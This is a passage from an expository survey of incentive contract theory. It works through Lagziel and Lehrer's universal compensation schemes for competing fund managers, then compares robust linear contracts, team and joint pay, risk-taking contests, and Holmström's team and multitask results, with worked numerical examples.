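The two-agent proof fails for larger groups, and Lagziel and Lehrer give a counterexample. Their scheme pays every agent an equal share whenever at least two results are the same, and can divide the money in any way when all the results differ. Suppose that three firms all hold the best asset. If one switches to another asset, the other two still have identical results, so everyone still gets a third and the firm that switched gains nothing. The best outcome is therefore an equilibrium in every market, although the scheme is not constant.

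This doesn't help the principal, because the same reasoning applies to the worst asset. If all three firms hold the risky bond, none can gain by leaving it either.

To exclude such schemes, Lagziel and Lehrer require *strong universality*: in every market, every set of choices that is best for the principal must be an equilibrium. This matters when several assets tie for the highest mean, because agents can then hold different assets and earn different results while all doing what the principal wants. Suppose three assets return 1%, 2% and 3% in half of all years, and 3%, 2% and 1% in the other half, so that each has a mean of 2%. Let the scheme pay everything to the agent with the highest result unless two results coincide. If each agent holds a different asset, the one in the middle always gets nothing. By copying a rival, that agent would create a tie and get a third. The original choices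 are therefore best for the principal but not an equilibrium, so the scheme is not strongly universal.

Under a strongly universal scheme, Lagziel and Lehrer prove, an agent's share cannot depend on its own result. Their proof uses independent copies of one random asset, but a market with two kinds of year is enough. Fix any list of results r₁, …, rₖ, and create one asset for each agent. In an ordinary year, asset j returns rⱼ. In a rare year, with probability q, each asset returns whatever amount gives all k assets the same mean. It is then best for the principal if each agent holds its own asset, so this must be an equilibrium. Now add one more asset to tempt Agent i:

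1. Let the new asset copy Agent i's own, except that it returns less than rᵢ in an ordinary year. It has a lower mean, so the original choices are still best for the principal. If the lower result paid more, Agent i would switch. So a lower result cannot pay more.
2. Let the new asset instead return more than rᵢ in an ordinary year and very little in the rare year. If the k original assets return enough in the rare year, the new one still has the lower mean. Switching to it costs Agent i at most q in expected share. If the higher result paid more, Agent i would switch for a small enough q. So a higher result cannot pay more either.

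Every set of choices is then an equilibrium, because no agent can affect its own share. But the scheme need not be constant. With three agents, the principal could use

f₁ = 1/3 + g(r₂) − g(r₃),
f₂ = 1/3 + g(r₃) − g(r₁),
f₃ = 1/3 + g(r₁) − g(r₂),

where g is any function with values between 0 and 1/3. The shares always sum to 1 and never fall below zero. Suppose that g is 0 for a return of nothing and 1/3 for a return of 10%. If Firm 1 earns 10% and the others earn nothing, Firm 1 gets a third, Firm 2 gets nothing and Firm 3 gets two-thirds. Firm 1's success has moved money from one rival to the other and left its own share unchanged. The abstract of the May 2015 version, which describes any policy that works in every market as independent of the firms' earnings, is therefore right for two agents but too strong for three.

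In other settings this property is desirable. In *Impartial division of a dollar*, de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman (2008) looked for ways to split a sum using the participants' opinions of one another, such that no one's report affects their own share. They also required the method to choose any division that agrees with all the reports. They found such methods for four or more participants and proved that none exists for three. The three-agent formula above doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't use opinions and so the second requirement doesn't apply to it. Impartial division removes each person's stake in their own report so that they have no reason to lie, but a principal who wants to motivate agents needs them to have a stake.

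### Why bad equilibria cannot be avoided

Strong universality is an odd requirement for a principal because it makes every outcome that is best for her an equilibrium, when what she wants is for every equilibrium to be best for her. The theorem for three or more agents therefore leaves open whether some scheme could be optimal in every market, meaning that each market has at least one equilibrium and all its equilibria are best for the principal.

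The rare-return argument from the two-agent proof works for any number of agents. Suppose all agents hold the asset that usually returns x and very occasionally z, and that this is an equilibrium, as universality requires. By the same reasoning as before, an agent that earns more than x while all the others earn x cannot get a larger share than it would by matching them. In the market with two sure assets, one returning x and the other the higher y, suppose all agents hold the asset that returns x. None of them gains by moving any of its money to the better asset, so this is a bad equilibrium. Every universal scheme therefore has a bad equilibrium in some market, and no scheme is optimal in all markets, not even the constant one.

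In the May 2015 version, Lagziel and Lehrer left for future work the related question of whether a scheme could still have a good equilibrium in every market if an agent's share always had to depend on its own result, whatever the others earned. For three agents, a majority rule can do this. If exactly two results match, those two agents get half each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each gets a third. An agent's result always affects its share, since the agent can join a matching pair or create one. When all three hold the best asset, any agent that switches risks losing its third, so the best outcome is an equilibrium in every market. But because the rule rewards conformity, all three holding the worst asset is also an equilibrium.

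### The limits on pay and the fixed sum

The impossibility result for two agents depends on limited shares, a fixed sum, unlimited returns and a principal who cares only about her mean return. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result, but not always in the principal's favor.

If shares could be negative or greater than 1, the linear relative scheme would need no bound. Any fixed positive slope would work in every market, because an agent would always maximise its expected pay by choosing the highest mean. The payments between agents would still cancel out. But an agent could owe far more than the prize. In the lottery market, M = 2 gives a slope of 1/8. If one firm holds the steady asset and its rival earns 100, the first firm's share is 0.5 − 98.5/8, or about −11.8, so it owes about $590,000 on a prize of $50,000.

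In equilibrium, both firms hold the lottery asset, always tie and never owe anything. But the threat of payment must still be credible, and a firm cannot pay more than it has. With any fixed limit on what a firm can lose or win, the impossibility result holds again, because the rare-return argument still works with that limit in place of 1.

In *The Tried-Stone Scheme and a Million-Dollar Bet*, Lagziel and Lehrer (2016) find a similar limit on using deposits to keep weaker fund managers out. They treat a penalty as feasible only if it comes from money the manager has already set aside, since invested money may be gone by the time the penalty is due. A good manager's compensation for tying up a deposit therefore has to come from a weaker rival's deposit. If the good manager could have earned more than 100% by investing its deposit, a rival's deposit of the same size cannot cover the lost return,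 so the scheme needs a limit on returns. They prove that if one manager can more than double its money while the other loses everything, no feasible contract based only on realised returns can separate them. They consider the restriction mild in practice because the investor can make the period as short as they like. A shorter period makes extreme returns less likely, but it also narrows the gap in mean return between good and bad assets, which reduces the reward for choosing well.

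The two-agent proof uses the fixed sum only in the final addition. If the principal may keep some of the money, she can pay each of two firms half when their results match and nothing when they differ. Every market then has one equilibrium in which both firms hold the best asset and another in which both hold the worst. If the firms care at all about their own earnings, both prefer the good equilibrium, which may help them settle on it, but neither can reach it alone. The rule also depends on exact ties, which separate portfolios rarely produce. Paying for close results instead would encourage the firms to copy each other rather than look for the best asset.

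Without a fixed sum, two firms can have a scheme with real incentives and a good equilibrium in every market. No such scheme can rule out bad equilibria, though, because the proof of this relies only on the limits on pay.

### A known bound, or a principal with limited wants

If the principal knows a bound on returns, the linear relative scheme serves every market within it. But the wider the range that a scheme has to cover, the weaker its incentives must be, and no change of formula can prevent this. Suppose that no result can exceed z and that two firms split the money equally if they tie. If we stop the rare-return argument at this z instead of letting it grow, it shows that a firm at y facing a rival at x can get at most

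(y − x)/(2(z − y))

above one half. This applies to any scheme with a good equilibrium in every market whose returns stay below z. Say the principal wants to cover year-end values from 0 to 100. A firm that ends the year with 1.05 when its rival has 1.00 can then receive at most 0.025 percentage points extra, or $12.63 on $50,000. The linear relative scheme pays $12.50 for the same lead if she subtracts 50 from each result and sets M = 50. Even a scheme that needs only one good equilibrium per market could therefore hardly do better here.

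Lagziel and Lehrer state their impossibility theorems for a risk-neutral principal, who values the millionth dollar as much as the first. If the principal's utility instead stays within a bound M at every amount she could end up with, their utility-based scheme works in every market, even without a bound on returns.

For example, suppose that each of two firms manages one unit of her money and that her utility from a total of w is w/(1 + w). This rises with w but never reaches 1, and w cannot be negative if no asset loses more than the money invested in it. She can then use

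f₁ = 1/2 + [U(2r₁) − U(2r₂)]/2

in any such market. In the lottery market, she would want about 7% of her money in the lottery asset, and both firms choose exactly that. A rival proposal to put everything in the steady asset would cost a firm about 0.8 percentage points of expected share.

The rare-return argument doesn't apply to this principal because she too gives the rare year little weight. However large z becomes, it adds less than 1 to her utility, so she prefers the sure asset once the year is rare enough. Similarly, a truncated scheme suits every market unless the principal values returns beyond M, which the scheme cannot reward.

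### What the principal could ask the agents

The theorems cover only schemes that depend on results. In the model, though, all the agents know the market, so the principal could ask each of them for a bound on returns before anyone invests, then use the linear relative scheme with the highest answer as M. If returns are bounded, there is then an equilibrium in which all the agents answer truthfully and hold the best asset. Each expects 1/k under any sufficiently large M, so none can gain by giving a different answer.

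This barely avoids the theorem, because the agents are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. But a firm that earns a commission on a worse asset has a reason to name an enormous bound M, because a larger M shrinks the penalty for holding that asset.

### Whether the demand is too strict

A scheme can fail the standard in these theorems because of a single contrived market that the principal will never meet. A weaker standard would be a fixed fraction of the best available mean, such as 90% or even 10%, but truncated schemes cannot guarantee that either. With M = 2, if the lottery asset's large payment rises from 100 to 10,000 and its probability stays at 0.1, the best available mean rises to about 1,001. The firms still stop when a good year brings them 2, so the principal still expects about 1.55.

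It is more realistic to assume that firms ignore small incentives. In the model, a firm responds to a reward of $2.43 as surely as to one of $121, so a principal who knows that returns never exceed 100 loses nothing by setting M = 100. Suppose instead that each firm has a private reason to prefer the worse asset, and chooses the better one only if it brings at least $50 more in expected new money. To keep the firms in the safe bond, M can then be no higher than 4.85. With that bound, the lottery market would yield only about 1.82 per unit.

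If the principal must choose a scheme before she knows which of the two markets she will face, she can compare her expected losses. With M = 100, she loses 0.0194 per unit in the two-bond market, because the firms take the risky bond. With M = 4.85, she loses about 9.08 per unit in the lottery market. The higher bound therefore gives the lower expected loss if the probability of the lottery market is above about 0.2% (one in 470). She can choose between the two bounds with only a rough idea of how likely very large returns are, and she doesn't need a scheme that is best in both markets.

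In contests where agents choose how hard to work rather than which asset to hold, the best reward rule also depends on how likely extreme outcomes are. In *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2018) found that a single prize for the winner produces the most total effort when extreme shocks are rare enough, but that sharing the prize money among several ranks is better when shocks have heavy tails, meaning that extreme luck is more common.

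## Theories that ask one scheme only for a guaranteed minimum

A universal scheme has to lead agents to the best available return in every market. A principal might instead settle for a guaranteed minimum. For each contract, she would work out the least it could earn her in any situation that fits what she knows, then choose the contract with the highest minimum. Economists call this *worst-case* or *robust* contract design.

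This approach owes much to the economist Robert Wilson. He complained that game theory treats too much as common knowledge, such as what one person believes about another's preferences, and thought it would become more realistic only if theorists kept relaxing such assumptions. Designers of auctions and contracts concluded that a good rule shouldn't depend on fine details of the setting.

### One agent with unknown options

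Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, applied this idea to a single agent who chooses an action that the principal cannot observe. Each action costs the agent something and produces a random output, which belongs to the principal. In the simplest case, the principal knows of one action, with mean output y and a cost c below y. The agent may have other actions available, and she does not know how likely they are. Both sides care only about expected money. The agent's pay can never be negative, a condition called *limited liability*.

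Suppose she pays the agent a share a of the output.

1. The agent can always take the known action, which earns it ay − c on average after costs.
2. If it chooses something else, that action must earn it at least as much. Costs are never negative, so its expected pay is at least ay − c.
3. For every dollar that the agent receives, the principal keeps (1 − a)/a dollars. She therefore expects at least (1 − a)/a × (ay − c), which equals (1 − a)(y − c/a).

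The principal cannot guarantee herself more than this, because the agent may have a free action with a mean output of y − c/a, which it likes as much as the known one. The guarantee is highest when a = √(c/y), where it equals (√y − √c)².

With y = 100 and c = 25, the best share is 50% and the guarantee is 25. If the agent has only the known action, the principal earns 50. If the agent also has a free action with a mean output just above 50, it takes that action and she earns about 25. A principal who knew that the agent's only alternative was to do nothing would pay a share of 25%, just enough for the agent to break even, and keep 75. But that share guarantees her nothing, since the agent would then prefer any free action that produces anything.

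In Lagziel and Lehrer's markets, where choosing a better asset takes the agent no extra effort, any positive share of the return would be enough. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply to such a contract, because the agent's reward has no fixed limit and is paid out of the return.

### Why a bonus does no better

Suppose the known action still costs 25 but produces 50 or 150 with equal probability. Giving the agent half the output still guarantees the principal 25. If the principal instead pays a bonus B only when output reaches 150, the agent expects B/2 − 25 from the known action. But the agent may also have a free action that produces 150 less often and nothing the rest of the time. The best bonus is then about 86.60, which guarantees the principal only 13.40. The guarantee is lower because the bonus pays the agent nothing for an output of 50, so the agent loses nothing by producing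 0 instead.

The principal can improve this contract by drawing a straight line through its pay at outputs of 0 and 150. The agent then receives 57.7% of output, so it still gets 86.60 for 150 but now also gets 28.87 for 50. The known action's value to the agent rises from 18.30 to 32.74, and the agent will choose another action only if it is worth at least that much. This raises the principal's guarantee to 23.96, even though she pays more for an output of 50 and no less for any other.

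Carroll's proof does the same for any contract. He plots pay against output, finds the worst case for the principal, and draws a line through that point that never falls below the plot. Paying according to this line raises the minimum the agent will accept and keeps the link between its earnings and the principal's. If the line pays something at zero output, the principal can drop that fixed payment without changing the agent's choice. A curved contract can sometimes match the best linear one, but not if each costly known action can produce every possible output.

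Limited liability is essential to the result. Without it, the principal in the first example could sell the agent the whole output for a fixed 75, and she would receive that sum whatever the agent did. The theorem also needs a wide range of possible actions that the principal doesn't know about. A common objection is that this range is too wide, since a manager can usually rule out some possibilities, such as high output for no effort. Carroll partly answers this objection by showing that a linear contract is still best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of mean output. He concedes that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a great deal from a harmful action, such as stealing all the output.

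### Other kinds of ignorance and random contracts

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) describes another version, in which the principal knows the cost and mean output of every action but not the probabilities behind the mean. Linear contracts again give the best guarantee. Expected pay under a linear contract depends only on mean output, so the unknown probabilities don't affect it. With any other contract, she must allow for the possibility that each action produces only the lowest or the highest possible output. The agent then responds only to its pay at those two extremes, and a straight line between them would serve her equally well. But a linear contract can fall far short of one tailored to the true probabilities. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the worst-case shortfall grows in proportion to the number of actions.

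Zuo (2026), in *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, extended the result to agents with several tasks and also considered teams whose members are themselves unsure of the probabilities and assume the worst. If any member's pay is not a straight-line function of the results, the only equilibrium that withstands this uncertainty is one where nobody makes any effort.

Carroll suggested that the principal could raise her guarantee by choosing her contract at random, but he left open what the best random contract looks like. Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, found a best random contract that draws only from linear contracts, and showed that the gain from randomizing can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that, in the example with y = 100 and c = 25, she offers a 25% share with probability 0.4 and a 50% share with probability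 0.6. If the agent's only alternative to the known action is to do nothing, it may do nothing at the lower share but works at the higher one, so she expects 0.6 × 50 = 30. If the agent also has a free action with a mean output of 50, it uses that action at either share, and she expects 0.4 × 37.5 + 0.6 × 25 = 30. No other set of actions brings her less, so randomizing raises her guarantee from 25 to 30. This improvement requires that the agent's options don't depend on which contract she draws.

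### Agents who can damage one another's results

With several agents, the principal must also decide how one agent's pay should depend on another's result. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2022) assumes that she doesn't know everything the agents can do, including to one another. It concludes that a contract must align the agents' interests, so that no agent gains from an outcome that hurts another.

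Dai and Toikka (2017), in an earlier draft with the same title, explained the danger with a winner-takes-all contest in which two agents split the bonus if they tie. Suppose each agent also has a free action that damages or takes credit for the other's work. An agent that uses it wins the whole bonus against any known action, but if both use it, they produce nothing and tie. If neither uses it, at least one expects no more than half the bonus and can get all of it by switching to the free action. The other then gets nothing for its work, so it switches too. In the only equilibrium, both agents use the free action and the principal pays the bonus for no output.

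The linear relative scheme has the same weakness. With two agents, an agent increases its share as much by lowering its rival's result one point as by raising its own by one point. This does no harm in Lagziel and Lehrer's model because each firm's choice of assets affects only its own return. If a firm could also reduce its rival's return, for example by trading against its positions, the scheme would reward it for doing so.

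Dai and Toikka proved that a contract that fails to align the agents' interests guarantees the principal no more than paying nothing. A contract aligns their interests if all their payments rise and fall together linearly. The best guarantee comes from giving each agent a fixed share of the team's total output. A partnership that must divide its whole output among its members also does best with fixed shares.

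The drawback is free riding. An agent bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only part of what that effort produces. Suppose again that the known actions produce a mean output of 100 at a total cost of 25, but n equal agents now divide this cost. If the principal pays out a share a of the output in total, Dai and Toikka's formula for her guarantee becomes

(1 − a)(100 − 25n/a).

The table shows her best choice for different team sizes.

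| Number of agents | Best total share for the agents | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.00 |
| 2 | 71% | 8.58 |
| 3 | 87% | 1.79 |
| 4 | none helps | 0 |

In a team of two, each agent has a cost of 12.5 and receives about 35% of the output. An agent would therefore accept a free action that reduced the team's output by 35.4, because the cost it saved would equal the pay it lost. If both agents have such an action, output falls from 100 to 29.3, of which the principal keeps 8.58. In a team of four, output can fall to zero in the same way, even if the agents receive all of it. The guarantee describes the worst case, and teams whose members have no such actions will do better.

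### Agents who work separately

In *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, Kambhampati (2024) models agents who can neither damage nor help each other's output. Each agent's output depends only on their own action and on luck, which is independent across agents. The principal still knows only some of the actions they can take. Under standard theory, she would have no reason to link their pay, because one agent's result contains no information about another's effort. Kambhampati showed that she should link it anyway, using *joint pay*, in which an agent's pay rises with a colleague's result.

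His main example has two agents. In the case he plots, each always succeeds if it takes the known action. If we let success be worth 100 and the action cost 25, the best individual contract pays 50 for success, as in Carroll's model. In the worst case, both agents have a free shortcut that succeeds just over half the time. The table compares three contracts when both agents use the shortcut.

| Contract | Pay for success if the colleague succeeds | Pay for success if the colleague fails | Expected pay per agent | Principal's earnings per agent |
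|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 50 | 50 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Joint | 50 | 0 | 12.50 | 37.50 |
| Relative | 40 | 60 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

Joint pay costs the principal the same as individual pay if both agents work, but less if both take the shortcut, because an agent that succeeds often has a colleague who fails. Relative pay costs only 40 per agent while both work, but the average payment for a success rises to 50 when both take the shortcut. Kambhampati proved that when two agents have the same options and the principal observes only success or failure, no symmetric relative contract has a better guarantee than the best individual one, and the best symmetric contract always uses joint pay.

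The 37.50 in the table is not a full guarantee, because the agents may have more than one shortcut. When one agent's chance of success falls, the other gains less from working and may accept a slightly worse shortcut, which in turn reduces what the first agent gains from working. Suppose each agent gets B if both succeed and nothing otherwise. As their chances of success fall together from 1 to p in small steps, each agent gives up a total of B(1 − p²)/2 in pay through its own switches to worse shortcuts. Each can save at most 25 in costs, so the decline stops where this total equals 25.

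At B = 50, that happens only at p = 0, and the principal may earn nothing. At B = 66.67, it happens at p = 1/2. She then earns 50 − 66.67/4 = 33.33 per agent, the same as when both agents work, and she earns no less in between. The larger joint bonus therefore guarantees her more than the individual guarantee of 25.

This calculation, like Kambhampati's theorem for two agents, assumes that the agents play the equilibrium that is best for the principal. If both can choose to do nothing, that is also an equilibrium under this bonus, since neither can earn it alone. For any number of agents, Kambhampati found a safer contract, which pays agent i

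(φ + β × the average output of the others) × its own output,

with suitable positive numbers φ and β. The first term rewards work even if nobody else produces anything. In the worst case, this contract matches the best individual contracts if the agents settle on the outcome the principal likes least, and beats them if they settle on the one she likes most. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (2025) also avoids relying on a favorable Nash equilibrium, by deriving bounds for coarse correlated equilibria, which allow a wider range of behavior.

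Some employers already use joint pay for people who work alone. Kambhampati cites a 2003 study of one company in which 3,287 of 3,795 salespeople had such contracts. Performance pay there weighted a person's own sales at 0.7 and the group's at 0.3. But the study couldn't rule out that peer pressure made these contracts effective, so it doesn't show that the company used them to protect against unknown shortcuts.

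### Why the theories give opposite advice

Lagziel and Lehrer's scheme lowers an agent's pay when its rivals do well, while those of Dai and Toikka and of Kambhampati raise it. The schemes' assumptions differ in several ways.

| | Lagziel and Lehrer | Dai and Toikka | Kambhampati |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total pay | Fixed | Varies with output | Varies with output |
| Cost to the agent of a better choice | None | Possible | Possible |
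| Effect on other agents' results | None | Possible | None |
| Luck | May be shared | May be shared | Independent |
| What the principal doesn't know | The assets, apart from a bound on returns | Some actions and their effects on others | Some actions |
| Effect of a colleague's success on pay | Lowers it | Raises it | Raises it |

The fixed sum by itself rules out joint pay. If an agent's success raised everyone else's share, its own share would have to fall, so it would have a reason to do badly. A principal with a fixed bonus pool must therefore use relative pay to give all her agents incentives.

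If total pay can vary and choosing a better asset takes no extra effort, the pay formula can either add a fraction of a colleague's return (joint pay) or subtract one (relative pay). As long as an agent also receives a positive fraction of its own return, it still wants the asset with the highest mean return. Unknown assets therefore don't by themselves favor either scheme. Joint pay has an advantage when work takes effort and agents may know easier ways to do it, because under joint pay the principal pays less if they all cut corners. Relative pay also becomes dangerous if agents can damage one another's results.

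*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024), a survey of standard contract theory, concludes that relative pay works better when the agents' results tend to rise and fall together. In that theory, the principal knows the possible actions and their probabilities. If most traders do badly in a falling market, one who does well has probably worked hard. This case matters for funds that invest in the same markets, but Kambhampati excludes it by assuming that each agent's luck is independent of the others'.

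Fleckinger and colleagues also find that joint pay is better when agents can collude. Schemes that divide a fixed sum are especially vulnerable to collusion. If two firms under the linear relative scheme agree to hold the worst asset, each still gets half the money. Even a small commission from the asset's issuer would then make the agreement profitable for both, although either might gain by breaking it. Under a contract that pays them a share of the output, the same agreement would reduce their own pay.

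## Theories with rank prizes, costly effort, several tasks or hidden skill

In Lagziel and Lehrer's basic model, all agents are equally able, choosing the better asset takes no effort, and the return measures everything the principal wants. Other theories drop some of these assumptions or restrict what she can observe. In most of them, the best reward rule again depends on something she may not know, such as each agent's ability or whether taking more risk raises the average return.

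### Prizes by rank

With two bonds, winner-takes-all could lead both firms to invest in the worse one. In *Gambling in Contests*, Seel and Strack (2012) studied a similar problem in a contest where players decide when to stop gambling. Each player starts with the same sum, which then rises and falls at random. Its average change per unit of time, called the *drift*, is fixed and can be negative. Players can stop at any time, but must stop if they reach zero. They cannot see one another's sums, and whoever ends with the most wins the prize. Some online casinos run tournaments of this kind. Seel and Strack also apply the model to managers of private equity funds, who invest in start-ups with no market price and compete for a bonus or a promotion.

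Suppose two players start with 100, the drift is −0.01, and the standard deviation of the change per unit of time is 1. If both stop immediately, they tie and each has a 50% chance of the prize. If one player instead continues until reaching either 101 or 0 while the other stops, that player's chance of winning rises to 97.7%, but their expected final sum falls to 98.7. Stopping immediately is therefore not an equilibrium, even though a principal who owns the money would want both players to do it.

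In equilibrium, the players' final sums must be so spread out that no one can reliably finish just above a rival. Seel and Strack find this spread from the condition that a player is always indifferent between stopping and continuing. With n players, starting sum x₀, drift μ and standard deviation σ, a player who stops at x wins with probability

u(x) = (1/n) × (exp(−2μx/σ²) − 1)/(exp(−2μx₀/σ²) − 1),

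up to the point where this reaches 1. When there is no drift, the formula reduces to x/(nx₀). Two players who start with 100 then end with any sum between 0 and 200 with equal likelihood. A player can produce this spread by secretly drawing a number between 0 and 100 and stopping once their sum has moved that far in either direction. The rival's chance of winning rises in a straight line with the rival's own final sum, so no fair gamble improves on it.

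The principal loses nothing on average when the gamble has no drift. But at a drift of −0.01, the two players end with 91.4 on average. She can lose less from a more unfavourable gamble because players stop sooner. At a drift of −0.1, they end with 98.5 on average. Seel and Strack proved that the expected loss is greatest when the drift is only slightly negative. They suggest paying for absolute success to remove the incentive to gamble.

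Nutz and Zhang (2022), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, kept payment by rank but asked how the principal should divide a fixed sum among the ranks. To get the highest average result, she should give equal prizes to everyone except the last-placed player when the drift is negative, and everything to the winner when it is positive. When the drift is zero, the division does not affect the average. Their formulas give the following average final sums for three players who start with 100.

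| Drift | Winner takes all | Prizes of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 | Prizes of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 95.5 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| −0.01 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 94.2 |
| −0.001 | 93.7 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 111.2 | 104.1 | 102.4 |

More unequal prizes make players willing to take more risk, so they gamble for longer. At a drift of −0.01, they play for about 1,900 units of time on average under winner-takes-all and about 580 if the first two share the money equally. Even then they lose something, because each still gambles to avoid last place. (The drift cannot be much higher than in the last row. Above 0.002, the winner-takes-all contest has no equilibrium in which players stop in finite time.)

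A truncated scheme with a bound M above 100 would work better for this principal. If the drift is negative, every gamble lowers a player's expected result, and capping results at M cannot make gambling attractive. Each player therefore stops at once and keeps 100. If the drift is positive, each player continues until they reach M or zero. The principal has to choose M, but she doesn't need to know the sign of the drift. She must be able to measure each result, however, whereas for rank prizes she only needs to know their order.

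Rank prizes suit a principal who will use only the best result, such as a client choosing one design from an architecture competition. Nutz and Zhang proved that winner-takes-all is best for this principal whatever the drift. With three players and no drift, the highest final sum averages 180 under winner-takes-all and 135 if the first two share the prize money equally, although the average over all three players is 100 in both cases. If the principal instead wants to raise the fifth-highest of ten results, and there is no drift, she should pay the top seven players equally.

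In *A Mean Field Competition*, Nutz and Zhang (2017) also studied a race in which a very large number of agents choose how hard to work. An agent's chance of finishing in the next moment is proportional to its effort, and the cost is proportional to the square of the effort. A principal who wants a given fraction of the agents to finish as soon as possible should pay only that fraction. Suppose she wants half of them to finish, and that both the prize money per agent and the cost coefficient are 1. If she splits the money equally among the first half, they finish in 0.83 units of time. If she spreads it over the first three-quarters, it takes 1.76 units for half the agents to finish. The best division also pays only the first half, but gives slightly more to those who finish earlier.

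Gambling can also have advantages when agents choose their effort. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize of 1, effort e costs e²/2, and the higher effort wins. Neither can settle on a fixed effort, because the other would either work slightly harder or give up. In equilibrium each chooses an effort at random between 0 and √2. The average effort is 0.94 and the expected cost is 1/2, which is also the cost of a steady effort of 1. Ryvkin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gambling in Contests* that letting contestants gamble can raise both their effort and their earnings compared with a contest of effort alone. With suitable limits on the gambling, the principal can obtain the maximum feasible effort.

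### Sharing the output of a team

In a contest, the principal can tell the agents' results apart, but members of a team may produce a single joint output. In 1982, the economist Bengt Holmström proved that if the members share the whole output and their pay depends only on the total, no sharing rule can give every member a reason to choose the efficient effort.

Suppose two agents choose efforts e₁ and e₂, their output is e₁ + e₂, and each bears a cost of half its effort squared. The surplus, which is output minus costs, is highest when both choose an effort of 1. Output is then 2 and the surplus is 1. If the agents split the output equally, each keeps only half of what an extra unit of its effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 1/2. Output falls to 1 and the surplus falls to 0.75.

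No other division solves this problem. Suppose both agents start with an effort of 1, and one reduces its effort by some t between 0 and 1.

1. The agent saves t − t²/2 in costs. To prevent the reduction, its pay must fall by at least that much when output falls from 2 to 2 − t.
2. The total doesn't reveal which agent worked less, so the same must be true of the other agent's pay.
3. Together, their pay must therefore fall by at least 2t − t². But output has fallen by only t, and the agents always share all of it. Since 2t − t² is larger than t, no division can meet both requirements.

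The loss grows with the size of the team. If ten agents share the output equally, each chooses an effort of 1/10, and the total surplus is 0.95 instead of 5.

Holmström's solution is to make the team's pay fall by more than its output. For example, each of the two agents gets 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one agent chooses an effort of 1, the other does best to match it. However, someone outside the team must keep the output when the agents miss the target. The rule also has a bad equilibrium in which both agents do nothing, because an agent whose colleague does nothing would need an effort of 2, which costs 2, to earn 1.

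If the principal can observe each agent's output, she can induce efficient effort even when the agents' total pay is fixed. Suppose that efforts cannot exceed 1 and that she promises the agents a total of 2. She uses the steepest version of the linear relative scheme, paying Agent 1 1 + e₁ − e₂ and Agent 2 the rest. Each extra unit of effort raises an agent's own pay by one unit, so both choose an effort of 1. But the principal still owes 2 if they produce less, so she bears any shortfall.

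### Paying for observed actions

When the principal can observe actions, she can also pay directly for the action she wants. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey by Dmitry Novikov, describes a scheme that he and Tsvetkov published in 2000. If an agent takes the planned action, the principal pays the agent's cost of taking it plus a small bonus. Otherwise the agent gets nothing.

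In the two-agent example, the principal could pay each agent 0.51 for an effort of exactly 1. An agent that complies earns 0.01 after costs, and an agent that does anything else earns at most zero. Complying is therefore a dominant strategy, which rules out the bad equilibrium that can arise under the group penalty. The principal pays 1.02 for an output of 2, keeping 0.98 of the available surplus of 1.

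The scheme also works when one agent's cost depends on what the others do. Suppose an effort of 1 costs an agent 0.5 if its colleague works and 1 if the colleague is idle. With a flat payment of 0.51, an agent that expected an idle colleague would stay idle too. The Novikov–Tsvetkov scheme would raise its payment to 1.01 if the colleague were idle, so it would still comply. The survey also reports Goubko's result that groups of agents who can pay one another have no reason to depart from the plan either, provided pay depends on everyone's actions in this way.

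To use this scheme, the principal must see what each agent does, know what each action costs, and decide in advance what each agent should do. Lagziel and Lehrer's principal sees only returns, and she would have little need for the agents' expertise if she knew which asset to tell them to choose.

A principal who sees only a noisy result faces a further cost if the agent dislikes risk, because she has to compensate the agent for uncertain pay. Holmström and Paul Milgrom found a simple rule for a setting in which the agent works continuously and the noise accumulates over time. The best contract is a fixed wage plus a share β of the final result, where

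β = 1/(1 + r × c″ × σ²).

Here r is the agent's aversion to risk, c″ measures how quickly the marginal cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance of the noise. If r is 2, c″ is 1 and the variance is 0.5, the best share is one half. If the variance is 2, the best share falls to one fifth. According to the survey, the linear pay rule comes from the continuous setting. In a one-period version with normally distributed noise, the principal can do better with very rare, very harsh penalties. By making them rarer and harsher, she can get arbitrarily close to the result she would get if she observed the effort.

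### When some of the work has no measure

Under this formula, noise weakens incentives but never removes them. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them.

For example, a school may want its teachers to prepare pupils for tests and to encourage their curiosity, but be able to measure only the test scores. Suppose a teacher gives attention t₁ to the tests and t₂ to curiosity, and the school values the result at 4t₁t₂. The teacher enjoys some work and would choose a total of 1 without any bonus. Any other total lowers the teacher's utility by (t₁ + t₂ − 1)²/2.

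On a fixed salary, the teacher doesn't mind how the attention is divided, so the school can ask for half on each task and get a value of 1. If the school adds a bonus b for each unit of t₁, the teacher can earn more without extra effort by moving attention from curiosity to tests, and so moves all of it. Total attention rises to 1 + b, but the value to the school falls to zero, however small the bonus is. If the teacher also cared about the mix of tasks, a bonus would shift attention more gradually, and the best bonus might be small instead of zero.

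Lagziel and Lehrer's impossibility theorem for two agents also leads to constant pay, but here because returns have no upper limit while rewards do. The agents in their markets have no unmeasured task to neglect, because the return measures everything the principal values. The principal is left with constant pay only if she insists on a single scheme for every market, whereas the school does best with a fixed salary even though it knows exactly what situation it faces.

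The remedies differ too. With an upper limit on returns, the investor can use the linear relative scheme, but an upper limit on test scores would not help the school, which needs a measure of curiosity or a way to give the two tasks to different people.

### Imitating skill

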